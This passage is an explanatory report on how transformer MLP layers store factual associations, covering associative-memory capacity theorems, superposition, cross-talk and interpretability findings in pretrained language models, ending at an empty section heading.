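# How MLP layers store facts: associative-memory theory and what is found in pretrained language models

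## Facts, MLP layers and the question of where the table is

Factual recall is the ability of a language model to complete a sentence such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with the right word when nothing in the sentence supplies it. The model has no database to look facts up in, so whatever ties Michael Jordan to basketball is in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Much of it seems to be in one kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and two lines of research have tried to work out how MLPs store facts. Theorists construct MLP weights that encode an explicit table of facts and prove how large such a table can get. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a trained network's output from its internal workings, search for the table in pretrained models. So far they have mostly found storage that is spread over many weights and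 that they cannot separate into individual facts.

In this literature, a *fact* is a stored pairing of an input with an answer. The input may be an athlete's name, or a subject and a relation ("Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of"). The pairing may be false, since a model can store a mistake in the same way.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers (12,288 in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework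 for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Properties of the text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space, and a property represented this way is called a *feature*. If some direction stands for "plays basketball", a component records that property by adding a vector in that direction.

Each layer updates the vector at each position in two ways. Attention moves information between positions, using many heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one and adds a weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors to the current vector. The MLP updates each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the token's output vector with the final vector. The token with the highest score is the most likely next token.

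Leaving out constant bias terms, the MLP computes

F(x) = V^T σ(W x),

where x is the vector that arrives from the residual stream, and W and V are matrices with m rows and d columns. The hidden width m is usually 4d. Multiplying x by W gives m numbers, each the dot product of x with one row w_i. The function σ then acts on every number separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The m results are the activations of the layer's neurons. Multiplying by V^T adds up the neurons' contributions:

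F(x) = σ(w_1·x) v_1 + … + σ(w_m·x) v_m.

Neuron i adds its output vector v_i, scaled by how well the input matches w_i.

Sanderson (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, shows how one neuron could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Suppose one direction stands for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan and a third for basketball, all nearly perpendicular, and that attention has already copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Let the neuron's input weights w_1 be the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions, with a bias of −1. For Michael Jordan, the dot product is 2 and the bias reduces it to 1. For Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and for a name that shares neither part it is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The neuron therefore acts as an AND gate, and if its output vector v_1 is the basketball direction, the layer adds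 "basketball" to the residual stream only for Michael Jordan. v_1 could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

MLP layers are large enough to hold many such neurons. In GPT-3, W and V each have about 604 million parameters per layer. Together they have 116 billion across the 96 layers, about two-thirds of the model's parameters.

### What single neurons hold

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors pointed out in 2017 that an MLP can be read as a memory, in which w_i detects a pattern and v_i supplies the response. Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), using a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 training texts that activated each one most, and had human annotators look for patterns.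 The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

Patterns of this sort are very different from a table of athletes. The neurons also acted in combination, with a typical input activating between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons. In every layer Geva and colleagues examined, the word ranked highest by the layer's output matched no single neuron's top word in at least 68 percent of the examples. When there was a match, the word was usually a very common one such as "the" or "of". Single neurons may thus store frequent phrases whole, while most of what a layer adds combines contributions from many neurons.

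They called w_i a key and v_i a value. The theory of associative memory uses these words differently, and this report follows the theory's usage from here on. A *key* e_x is the vector that stands for the question x, such as the residual-stream vector for "Michael Jordan". A *value* u_y is the vector that stands for the answer y. There is a key for each of the N facts and a value for each of the M possible answers, whereas each of the m neurons has its own w_i and v_i. The two usages coincide only if each fact has a neuron to itself.

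### Superposition and the tools for looking past it

Neurons rarely match single features in language models. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network holds more features than it has dimensions or neurons, with some interference between them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in very small networks that had to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was rarely active, the network held more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This works because rarely active features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out the small errors that remain.

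A high-dimensional space can hold a great many directions that barely overlap. In 12,288 dimensions, for example, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.009 in magnitude.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that superposition leaves stored associations intact, because a matrix still maps the Michael Jordan direction to the basketball direction when neither lines up with a neuron. This is right for a single matrix, but an MLP has two, with a nonlinearity σ between them that acts on each neuron separately. A feature spread over fifty neurons goes through fifty separate thresholds, and whether it crosses each one also depends on which other features are present. The model still produces the association, but it is much harder to read off the weights.

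Researchers have a few standard tools for such cases. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to sort athletes by sport from the vectors at their surnames. If it succeeds on names it has not seen, the sport can be read from those vectors, though the model may not use it. *Ablation* replaces part of the model's activity with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The damage to the answer indicates how much the answer depended on that part. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few active features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. A *transcoder* also uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

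### The usual picture of recall

Most work on recall starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Early attention heads combine the tokens of a name at its last token, a step that later work added to the account. Early MLP layers then add attributes of the entity at that position, many of them irrelevant to the question. The relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention heads in later layers use it to copy out the one attribute that fits.

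The evidence came from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with about 1,200 prompts for each. To measure how much information a vector held about its subject, the team converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. This share rose to nearly half at the last token of the subject's name. Zeroing the early MLP updates in GPT-2, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. The vocabulary ranking is only an approximation, especially in early layers, but the ablation results are consistent with it.

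MLPs may not hold the whole table. In 68 percent of GPT-2's answers, an attention update made the right word the top prediction at the last position, and in 30 percent of those cases the weights of some attention head already linked the subject's tokens to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but traces recall in the newer Qwen-type models more to attention.

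The order of events has held up better. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the state at the last position from one prompt into another, in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Copying from a prompt about France's language into one about France's capital made the model answer "French" from the middle layers on. Copying from a prompt about Japan's capital did not produce "Tokyo" until 10 to 16 layers later. Agarwal also found that swapping the vectors at the country's token worked almost every time in early layers. This is weak evidence of where the lookup happens, because a swap that early is close to swapping the word itself.

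Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested more directly where the lookup happens. For 2,000 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a minimal set of layers that the entity's vector had to pass through for the model to answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers in between. For about four in five facts, a different set of layers also worked, although it is unclear whether the model ever uses this backup when researchers don't intervene. They conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is misleading.

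### Three ways to store a table

The simplest table has *one neuron per fact*, as in the Michael Jordan example. Each neuron could be read as one entry, with w_i matching a name and v_i matching a sport. Ablating a neuron would delete its fact and no others. Such a layer can store m facts.

A *sum of outer products* puts all facts into the same weights. The outer product u e^T of two vectors is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is u_i e_j. Applied to e, if e has length 1, it returns u; applied to anything perpendicular to e, it returns zero. An associative memory adds up one such matrix for every fact. Writing f(x) for the right answer to x,

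A = Σ_x u_f(x) e_x^T.

Reading out the fact x then gives

A e_x = u_f(x) + Σ_{x'≠x} (e_x'·e_x) u_f(x').

The first term is the answer. The second is *cross-talk*, the unwanted contribution of all the other facts, which stays harmless as long as the keys are nearly perpendicular and there are not too many facts.

The entries of A look like noise. With random keys and values, one fact contributes about 1/d to a typical entry, while all N facts together contribute about √N/d, so with 10,000 facts each accounts for about 1 percent of the entry's size. A alone does not determine which pairs were stored, because many different sums of outer products give the same matrix. But anyone who has the key e_x can multiply A by it and read off the answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) constructs a similar MLP, in which every neuron's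 output vector blends the answers to all N facts. Ablating one neuron in a wide layer of this kind would weaken many facts slightly and probably erase none.

In a *code spread over several layers*, no single layer holds the pairing. A team at Google DeepMind that studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports gave a reason a network might need such a code. Suppose the input is just the first-name vector plus the surname vector, and one neuron should fire for every basketball player. Its dot products with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same sum as those with Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so if it fires for both players, it must also fire for at least one of the two invented names. Early layers could avoid this by scrambling each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the others, and later layers could then use that vector to look up the sport. In the pure form of this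 scheme, a linear probe for sport would do no better than chance on the scrambled vectors, and an inspector would have to work out the scrambling before the later weights matched anything recognisable.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports dependence on several layers at once in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The first attention layer and the next eight MLP layers together had a recovery score of 0.943, compared with 0.781 for the MLP layers alone and 0.238 for the attention layer alone. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. These results do not establish a code, because they would also fit a table with entries in many layers.

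### Two questions

Two questions about how models store facts are easy to confuse: how many facts a given number of parameters can hold, and whether a person can find a given fact in the weights. Answering one does little to answer the other.

A table with one neuron per entity is easy to read but wasteful. Each neuron in GPT-3 has 2d = 24,576 weights, and the model has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, so it could store attributes for at most 4.7 million entities. Nichani and colleagues prove that if facts share weights, an MLP can store a number of them close to proportional to its parameter count, which is in the billions for GPT-3. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a pretrained model has them or that anyone could read them. They also note that studies of where models store facts have not considered capacity.

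Researchers can test a model's capacity by counting its correct answers, without examining its internals. Locating a fact inside the model requires more evidence, and researchers use different standards for it. One standard might be to name the neurons whose removal deletes that fact and no other, and another might be to read the answer from the weights without running the model. Being able to change a fact is weaker evidence of its location than it seems, because the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where tracing methods locate it, as Hochman and colleagues note.

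In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) call the search through pretrained models "forensic" and instead build MLPs around facts they choose. They therefore start with the keys and the list of facts, both of which someone inspecting a pretrained model has to recover.

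## Storing facts as a sum of outer products

Multiplying the associative memory A = Σ_x u_f(x) e_x^T by a key e_x gives the right value plus cross-talk. The memory returns whichever of the M possible answers y has the highest score u_y·A e_x, just as a language model picks its most likely next token. The *margin* of a fact is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The memory returns a fact correctly if the margin is positive, and the *storage capacity* is the largest number of facts the memory can return correctly.

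### Three facts in two dimensions

Suppose a memory with d = 2 stores two facts, that Michael Jordan plays basketball and that Babe Ruth plays baseball. Let Jordan's key be (1, 0) and Ruth's (0, 1), and let the value for basketball be (0, 1) and the value for baseball (1, 0). The outer product for Jordan has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the one for Ruth has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their sum, A, has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying A by Jordan's key gives (0, 1), the value for basketball. The two keys are perpendicular, so there is no cross-talk and both margins are 1.

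Two dimensions have no room for a third perpendicular key. Let Tiger Woods have the key (0.6, 0.8) and golf the value (0, −1). Adding this fact changes the rows of A to (0, 1) and (0.4, −0.8), which gives these scores:

| Key | Basketball | Baseball | Golf | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | basketball |
| Babe Ruth | −0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | baseball |
| Tiger Woods | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | baseball (wrong) |

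The memory still returns the right sport for Jordan and Ruth, with smaller margins of 0.4 and 0.2, but it returns baseball for Woods. His key overlaps with Ruth's by 0.8, so reading it out also adds 0.8 of baseball. It overlaps with Jordan's by 0.6, which adds 0.6 of basketball. Because basketball and golf point in opposite directions, this cancels most of golf.

A 2 × 2 matrix can still store all three facts. Changing the top left entry of A from 0 to −1 lowers baseball's score for Woods to 0.2, so golf has the highest score at 0.4, and the other two answers stay correct. The plain sum of outer products is easy to write down and analyse, but another matrix of the same size can sometimes recall more facts correctly.

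### How large cross-talk gets

For any number of facts, the score of answer y to question x is

u_y·A e_x = Σ_x' (u_y·u_f(x')) (e_x'·e_x).

Suppose all keys and values are random unit vectors in d dimensions, and every question has a different answer. Two random unit vectors have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative, so they are nearly orthogonal when d is large. In the score of the right answer y, the term for x itself is 1 × 1 = 1, which is the signal. Every other term is a product of two small dot products, of size about 1/d. Since their signs are random, these N − 1 terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √N/d. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) relies on this near-orthogonality to treat a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories.

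A wrong answer gets cross-talk of the same size but no signal. (Its score also contains two terms of size 1/√d, which matter little once N is much larger than d.)

With d = 1,000, cross-talk is about 0.1 for 10,000 facts and 0.32 for 100,000. Both are well below the signal of 1, but only the smaller memory works. Cross-talk affects the scores of the right answer and each wrong answer separately, so with 100,000 facts the difference between the two scores averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A given wrong answer scores higher than the right one only about 1.3 percent of the time, but there are 99,999 wrong answers, so on average about 1,300 of them score higher. With 10,000 facts, the standard deviation is about 0.15. A given wrong answer then scores higher less than once in a hundred billion comparisons, and the chance of even one error among all 10,000 facts is well under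 1 percent.

The largest of N random scores is about √(2 ln N) times their typical size. The strongest rival therefore scores about √(2N ln N)/d, which is 0.43 in the smaller memory and 1.5 in the larger one. This score is less than 1 when d² > 2N ln N.

### From order d to order d²

Teuvo Kohonen introduced this construction in 1972 as the correlation matrix memory, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Shun-ichi Amari and James Anderson published related models the same year. The best-known descendant is John Hopfield's 1982 network, in which key and value are the same. It stores patterns of d plus and minus signs and is meant to settle into the nearest stored pattern when it starts from a damaged copy. It can hold about 0.14d patterns, or 140 for d = 1,000, according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories*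 (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026).

That is far fewer than the 10,000 facts in the example above, although both memories have about d² weights. A Hopfield network stores fewer because it has to reconstruct the pattern itself, while the memory above only has to choose the right answer from a known list. Reading out one of the 10,000 facts gives the right value, a vector of length 1, plus a cross-talk vector of length √(N/d), or about 3.2. This is too much cross-talk to reconstruct the value. But the cross-talk is spread over 1,000 directions, so its component along any one answer is only about 0.1, which is small enough to choose correctly from the list.

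Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. A pattern of d signs contains d bits, so d² weights with a few bits each have room for on the order of d patterns. Picking one of 10,000 answers takes only about 13 bits, so the same weights have room for many more facts of this kind.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Nichani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem. If keys and values are random unit vectors, each answer belongs to only one question, and d² exceeds N by a sufficient power of log N, then A returns all N facts correctly with high probability. A has d² entries, so the number of facts it can store is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. To prove this, they compute the mean (1) and variance (about 2N/d²) of the difference between the right answer's score and one rival's, bound the chance that it is negative, and add up these chances over all pairs of questions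 and rivals. Every answer stays correct even when each entry of A is rounded to O(log d) bits.

Barnfield and colleagues have since found the exact constants. The plain sum returns all N facts once d² exceeds 8N ln N. The best possible matrix does so once d² exceeds 2N ln N, and below that threshold no matrix can. For d = 1,000, the plain sum can store about 13,000 facts and the best matrix about 46,000. These formulas apply in the limit of large d, and Giorlandino and colleagues found that the memories they trained stored somewhat more facts than the formulas predict.

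The factor of four comes from a small number of facts whose right answers happen to score too low, because in the plain sum the scores of right answers vary as much as those of wrong ones. Giorlandino and colleagues observed that trained matrices avoid this by raising the score of each right answer just above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Barnfield and colleagues build a similar correction into their proof. They reserve a small share of the dimensions, find the facts with low margins, and store them a second time in the reserved dimensions.

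Perfect recall may also be too strict a standard. When N is proportional to d², without the logarithm, no matrix can rank every right answer first, but the right answers can stay near the top. In the example with 100,000 facts, the right answer typically ranks in the top few percent. Barnfield and colleagues point out that such a ranking would be useful if later layers refine it.

The theorem requires keys that are not all perpendicular to each other. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular vectors, so a memory with no cross-talk can hold at most d facts. Storing more than d facts requires superposition, and using random vectors as keys makes this possible with little interference.

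Random unit vectors are also *isotropic*, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. Giorlandino and colleagues note that stretching a Gaussian cloud of keys or values along some directions does not change the capacity of the best matrix, because the matrix can undo the stretch. The plain sum does not correct for the stretch, and neither result covers keys that form clusters.

The parameter count leaves out the keys and values. For 10,000 facts and d = 1,000, A has 1 million entries, while the keys and values together have 20 million. Nichani and colleagues argue that these vectors belong to the wider network, which uses them for many other things, so the memory has to work with them as they are. That is reasonable for one matrix inside a transformer, but it means the theorem counts only the parameters needed to pair questions with answers, not those needed to recognise them.

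### When many questions share an answer

The condition that each answer belongs to only one question matters because shared answers add more noise. Suppose K questions share the answer y, and the memory is queried with a different question x. Each of the K facts, with its own question x', contributes (u_y·u_y)(e_x'·e_x) to the score of y. The first factor is exactly 1 instead of about 1/√d, so the K terms add up to about √(K/d), which reaches the size of the signal when K is about d.

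If d = 1,000 and there are again 10,000 facts, but only five answers with 2,000 questions each, every answer gets cross-talk of about √2. This is larger than the signal, and the plain sum is right only about 40 percent of the time. With 10,000 different answers, a matrix of the same size was almost always right, even though each answer took 13 bits to specify instead of 2.3.

A better matrix would help only so much. The score u_y·A e_x is the dot product of e_x with the vector A^T u_y. With M answers there are M such vectors, so only M·d numbers affect the result, however many entries A has. For a small fixed M, the capacity is therefore of order d, as in ordinary linear classification. Nichani and colleagues found that an MLP can exceed this limit. In their experiments with 32 shared answers, the number of facts it could store still grew in proportion to md, where m is its hidden width.

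*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) proved a version of the limit for the plain sum. If more than about 3d equally weighted facts share one answer, the expected error rate is at least 5 percent. The paper compares its capacity of about d facts with that of Hopfield networks. This capacity differs by a factor of d from the one Nichani and colleagues found, but the results don't conflict, because Cabannes and colleagues let the most common answer keep a fixed share of all questions as N grows, while Nichani and colleagues give every question its own answer.

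### Narrower matrices and one step of training

Theorem 1 also covers matrices of limited rank. A matrix of rank m is the product of two narrower ones, like an MLP of hidden width m without its nonlinearity. Nichani and colleagues multiply the plain sum of outer products by Σ_i v_i v_i^T, where v_1, …, v_m are random vectors. Apart from a scale factor, this second matrix is close to the identity when m is large, but it adds noise when m is small. The product still recalls every fact correctly if md exceeds N by logarithmic factors. The capacities that Giorlandino and colleagues calculated imply that, with the best choice of weights, a matrix of rank d/2 can store about 92 percent as much as a full-rank one, and a matrix of rank d/4 about 62 percent. They proved that these capacities can be reached, but it is not yet known whether a rank-limited matrix could store more.

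A single step of gradient descent can produce the plain sum of outer products. If A starts at 0 and the loss is minus the sum of the right answers' scores, the gradient is −Σ_x u_f(x) e_x^T, so one step sets A to the sum of outer products multiplied by the learning rate.

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which raises the score of the right answer and lowers the scores of wrong ones. For this loss, Bietti and colleagues proved that gradient descent with fixed keys and values always yields the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products, including some that pair questions with wrong answers. We can tell little about what a matrix stores from this form alone, because every d × d matrix can be written this way once the keys and values span all d dimensions.

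Nichani and colleagues also trained linear memories with cross-entropy and recorded the largest N at which accuracy reached 99 percent. This maximum grew as the theory predicts, with d² proportional to N log N.

### Frequent and rare facts

So far we have counted every fact equally, but in text some facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. Cabannes and colleagues modelled this with a power law, in which the x-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to x^(−α), with α greater than 1. They define error as the probability of a wrong answer to a question drawn at random with these frequencies.

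Some errors are unavoidable because the training data never contained the fact. With T training examples, a memory of unlimited size would still have an error of about T^(−1+1/α). The rest come from the limited size of the matrix. If it stores the P most common facts and no others, it gets the remaining ones wrong, and these have a total frequency of about P^(1−α). With shared answers, P can be about d. Together this gives

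error ≈ d^(1−α) + T^(−1+1/α),

up to constants and logarithms. For α = 2, the terms are 1/d and 1/√T. A memory with d = 1,000 would then need about a million examples before its size became the main source of error, and beyond that point more data would hardly help. Simulations by Cabannes and colleagues followed the predicted curves closely.

The formula assumes that the memory stores only some of the facts and gives them equal weight. If it stores all N facts with equal weight, it exceeds its capacity, and error stays high until d is about as large as N. Weighting each fact by its frequency avoids this, but cross-talk from the most common facts then obscures the rare ones, so only about d^(1/(2α)) facts can be recalled. For α = 2 and d = 1,000, that is about six facts instead of roughly a thousand. Error then falls only as d^(−(α−1)/(2α)), or d^(−1/4) for α = 2, so halving it requires a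 d 16 times as large.

Under the conditions of Theorem 1, where answers are not shared, P can be close to d², and the first term would improve to d^(−2(α−1)). This is about as good as possible, because Nichani and colleagues proved that the average cross-entropy loss of a model with B bits cannot fall faster than B^(1−α), whatever its design.

### What the optimiser changes

Training determines how much weight each fact gets. Starting from A = 0, one gradient step on a very large batch weights facts by their frequency, which is the poor scheme described above. Many steps on small batches come closer to equal weights, because a fact that is already stored produces almost no gradient. Cabannes and colleagues found that a high learning rate stores a fact after a few examples but can overwrite older facts, while a low rate protects older facts but may never store the rare ones. They suggest starting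 with a high rate and lowering it as the memory fills up.

Large language models cannot easily use tiny batches or very high learning rates. Cabannes and colleagues found that Adam, the standard optimiser for such models, helped when batches were large. They tested a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and they attribute the benefit to more even weights across facts. Layer normalisation, which rescales the memory's output to a fixed length, also helped. These experiments used only 100 facts, which shared five answers.

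Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, studied the newer optimiser Muon in a setting with distinct answers. Muon keeps the directions of a gradient matrix but makes its strength nearly equal in all of them, so the most frequent facts no longer dominate. One step of ordinary gradient descent stores about d^(1/(2α)) facts, the same as before, while one step of Muon stores about d^(1+1/(2α)). For α = 2 and d = 1,000, that is about six facts for gradient descent and 5,600 for Muon, ignoring logarithmic factors. Muon needs much larger batches to achieve this, and its advantage is mostly speed. In a simplified model of longer training, gradient descent takes about 2α steps to store d facts and Muon takes one, but both then approach the limit of about d² facts at the same rate.

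Reaching that limit can also take more data. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed a one-layer transformer that must find the relevant token in a sequence before looking up the answer. When sequences were short, a few gradient steps could reach near-optimal capacity with close to the minimum number of training examples. For long sequences, the model needed either more parameters than the optimum or more examples, because a smaller d increases interference among the tokens, which makes the relevant one harder to find.

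## An MLP as the memory of a one-layer transformer

A d × d matrix can store at most about d² facts, so a linear memory can only grow if the embeddings grow too. An MLP can also grow by increasing its hidden width m while d stays fixed. Nichani and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that an MLP with 2md parameters can store N facts once md exceeds N by logarithmic factors. They then place such an MLP behind an attention layer and work out how large a one-layer transformer must be when it first has to find the question among other tokens.

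### How a random layer reduces cross-talk

The basic construction for the MLP F(x) = V^T σ(Wx) uses random Gaussian vectors as the rows w_1, …, w_m of W, so the first layer contains no facts. The output vector of neuron i is

v_i = (1/m) Σ_x u_f(x) h_k(w_i·e_x).

This is a sum of the values of all N facts, each weighted by how neuron i responds to the fact's key. The function h_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. The first two are h_1(z) = z and h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. For two unit vectors e and e' and a random Gaussian w, the average of h_j(w·e) h_k(w·e') is (e·e')^k if j = k, and zero otherwise. Since σ is itself a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, averaging over many neurons keeps the k-th term and removes the others. Up to a constant factor, this gives

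F(e_x) ≈ Σ_x' u_f(x') (e_x·e_x')^k.

With k = 1, this is the sum of outer products. A higher power leaves the weight of the right fact at 1 and shrinks the weights of all others. If d = 1,000, two keys typically overlap by about 0.03, which squares to about 0.001. With 100,000 facts and k = 2, cross-talk falls from 0.32 in the linear memory to about 0.02.

That figure assumes an unlimited number of neurons. With m neurons, the average is off by about 1/√m for each fact. This error is multiplied by the typical overlap between two values, 1/√d, and N such terms with random signs add up to noise of about √(N/(md)). For 100,000 facts, d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the noise is about 0.1, the same as in the linear memory that held 10,000 facts. Raising k therefore stops helping once d^k is larger than m, which happens at k = 2 in a language model with m = 4d. Beyond that point, the capacity is about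 md.

The full proof stores the facts in the first layer instead. Both w_i and v_i start out random, and the proof then adds to each w_i a small weighted sum of all N keys, where the weights depend on the neuron and on each fact's value. It treats the output as linear in these changes, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel. The interference from each other fact is now multiplied by an extra factor e_x·e_x', which weakens it even when the two facts have the same answer. Theorem 2 therefore allows several questions to share an answer, which Theorem 1 does not.

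The theorem is also limited to polynomial activation functions. Both their degree and the power of the logarithm grow as d shrinks relative to N. If d is about N^ε, both are proportional to 1/ε, so "up to logarithms" can hide a large factor when d is very small. Nichani and colleagues ran their experiments with ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but the largest N that their trained MLPs could recall with 99 percent accuracy still followed the predicted curve, with md proportional to N log N.

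### A question hidden among noise

So far the memory has received the key directly. In a transformer, the parts of a question are scattered over a text, and Nichani and colleagues designed a synthetic task with this property. The task has S subjects and R relations. For example, the subjects could be countries and the relations "capital" and "president". Each pair of a subject s and a relation r has one answer a*(s, r), so there are N = SR facts. No answer belongs to two relations, and each relation has at most D different answers.

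A training sequence contains one subject and one relation at random positions, an end marker at the last position, and random noise tokens everywhere else. The model has to predict the answer at the end marker, so it must pick out the two relevant tokens and store the answers for all SR subject-relation pairs.

The transformer has one attention layer with H heads of width d_h, followed by an MLP. Every token z has a random unit vector φ(z) as its embedding. The attention layer has 4Hd_h·d parameters and the MLP has 2md.

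In both solutions below, attention first filters out the noise. Each head handles a subset of the subjects and relations. Its key and query matrices combine into a large constant times the sum of outer products φ(z) φ(end)^T over the tokens z in that subset. If one of these tokens occurs in the sequence, the head attends to it. If none does, the head attends to the end marker and adds nothing. This works if the combined width of the heads, Hd_h, is at least S + R, up to logarithmic factors.

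### Facts in the attention layer

Theorem 3 needs no MLP. The value and output matrices of a head turn a subject into the sum of the embeddings of all its answers, and do the same for a relation. "France" would add Paris and the French president, while "capital" would add Paris, Berlin, Tokyo and every other capital. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it scores about 2, and every other answer scores about 1 or 0. The proof keeps the error of each part below 1/5, so the right answer still scores highest.

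This solution depends on the rule that relations do not share answers. If "born in" and "lives in" both had cities as answers, a person's birthplace and home could both score 2, and the model could not tell them apart. The model stores two lists and finds their overlap, so no weight matrix in this solution pairs "France, capital" with Paris.

The sums also have to fit into the embedding space, so d must be at least as large as R and D, up to logarithms. If R is at least D, the total number of attention parameters can be close to SR, the number of facts. The construction needs more parameters if a relation has many possible answers. For example, almost every country has its own capital, so D is close to S, and the construction needs on the order of S² parameters rather than SR.

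### Facts in the MLP

In Theorem 4, attention only passes φ(s) + φ(r) to the MLP, with the subject and the relation projected into separate halves of the embedding space. The MLP then looks up the answer.

A linear memory could not do this lookup directly. Applied to a sum, it returns the output for the subject plus the output for the relation, which is the same kind of vote as in Theorem 3. The MLP needs its nonlinearity to respond to the combination. Nichani and colleagues again use a random first layer, and they choose output vectors for which a stored fact (s', r') contributes to the question (s, r) in proportion to

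(φ(s)·φ(s'))^p (φ(r)·φ(r'))^k,

where both overlaps are taken within their halves of the space. "France, president" has the same subject as "France, capital", so the first factor is large, but the second is close to zero. The product therefore suppresses facts that match only half of the question.

The two solutions have these size conditions, all up to logarithms:

| Size | Facts in attention (Theorem 3) | Facts in the MLP (Theorem 4) |
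|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension d | at least R and D | at least a small power of S and R |
| Combined head width Hd_h | at least S + R | at least S + R |
| MLP width m | no MLP | at least the number of facts that share any one answer |
| Product md | no MLP | at least SR |

The condition on m reflects the extra interference between facts that share an answer. With a finite number of neurons, C such facts add noise of about √(C/m). For example, if 9,000 athletes play three sports, at least one sport has 3,000 or more athletes, so m must exceed 3,000 by logarithmic factors. In the best case, every fact has its own answer and C is 1. On average C is about S/D, and it is at most S.

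Filtering can take more parameters than storage. The condition on the heads implies at least 4d(S + R) attention parameters. With 10,000 subjects, 100 relations and d = 1,000, the model needs about 40 million parameters to pick out the subject and relation, but there are only 1 million facts to store. The total stays close to the number of facts only if d is not much larger than R. Theorem 4 allows such a small d because m can grow instead, but large language models have embedding dimensions in the thousands.

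Both constructions also work when only some of the SR pairs have an answer to learn, and the storage requirement then falls to about the number of those pairs.

### What trained models could hold

To test the theorems, Nichani and colleagues trained transformers with different ratios of attention width and MLP width to d. They set S = R and D = 8, drew the answers at random, and used sequences of 32 tokens. For each model, they searched for the largest table on which it reached 99 percent accuracy. The number of facts in that table grew linearly with the total parameter count across these ratios. The trend was the same with other numbers of heads, with D = S, and with many more subjects than relations (S = R²).

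They also kept one table of 1,024 facts fixed (S = R = 32, D = 8) and varied the sizes of attention and the MLP. More attention parameters could make up for fewer MLP parameters, and vice versa, as long as attention remained large enough to filter out the noise. Success depended on the total number of parameters, so a model can apparently split the facts between attention and the MLP. Neither theorem covers this case.

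Theorems 2, 3 and 4 prove only that good weights exist. The experiments show that Adam finds weights that store a comparable number of facts, but they don't show that these weights resemble either construction. Nichani and colleagues did not inspect the trained weights, and counting correct answers cannot settle the question because both constructions predict the same linear growth. They remark that gradient descent could learn the MLP of Theorem 2, since the linearised version has a convex loss and therefore no poor local minima. They leave open whether larger models use similar memories, and whether one could use a probe to determine if a particular fact is in the attention matrices or the MLP.

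### The lower bound in bits

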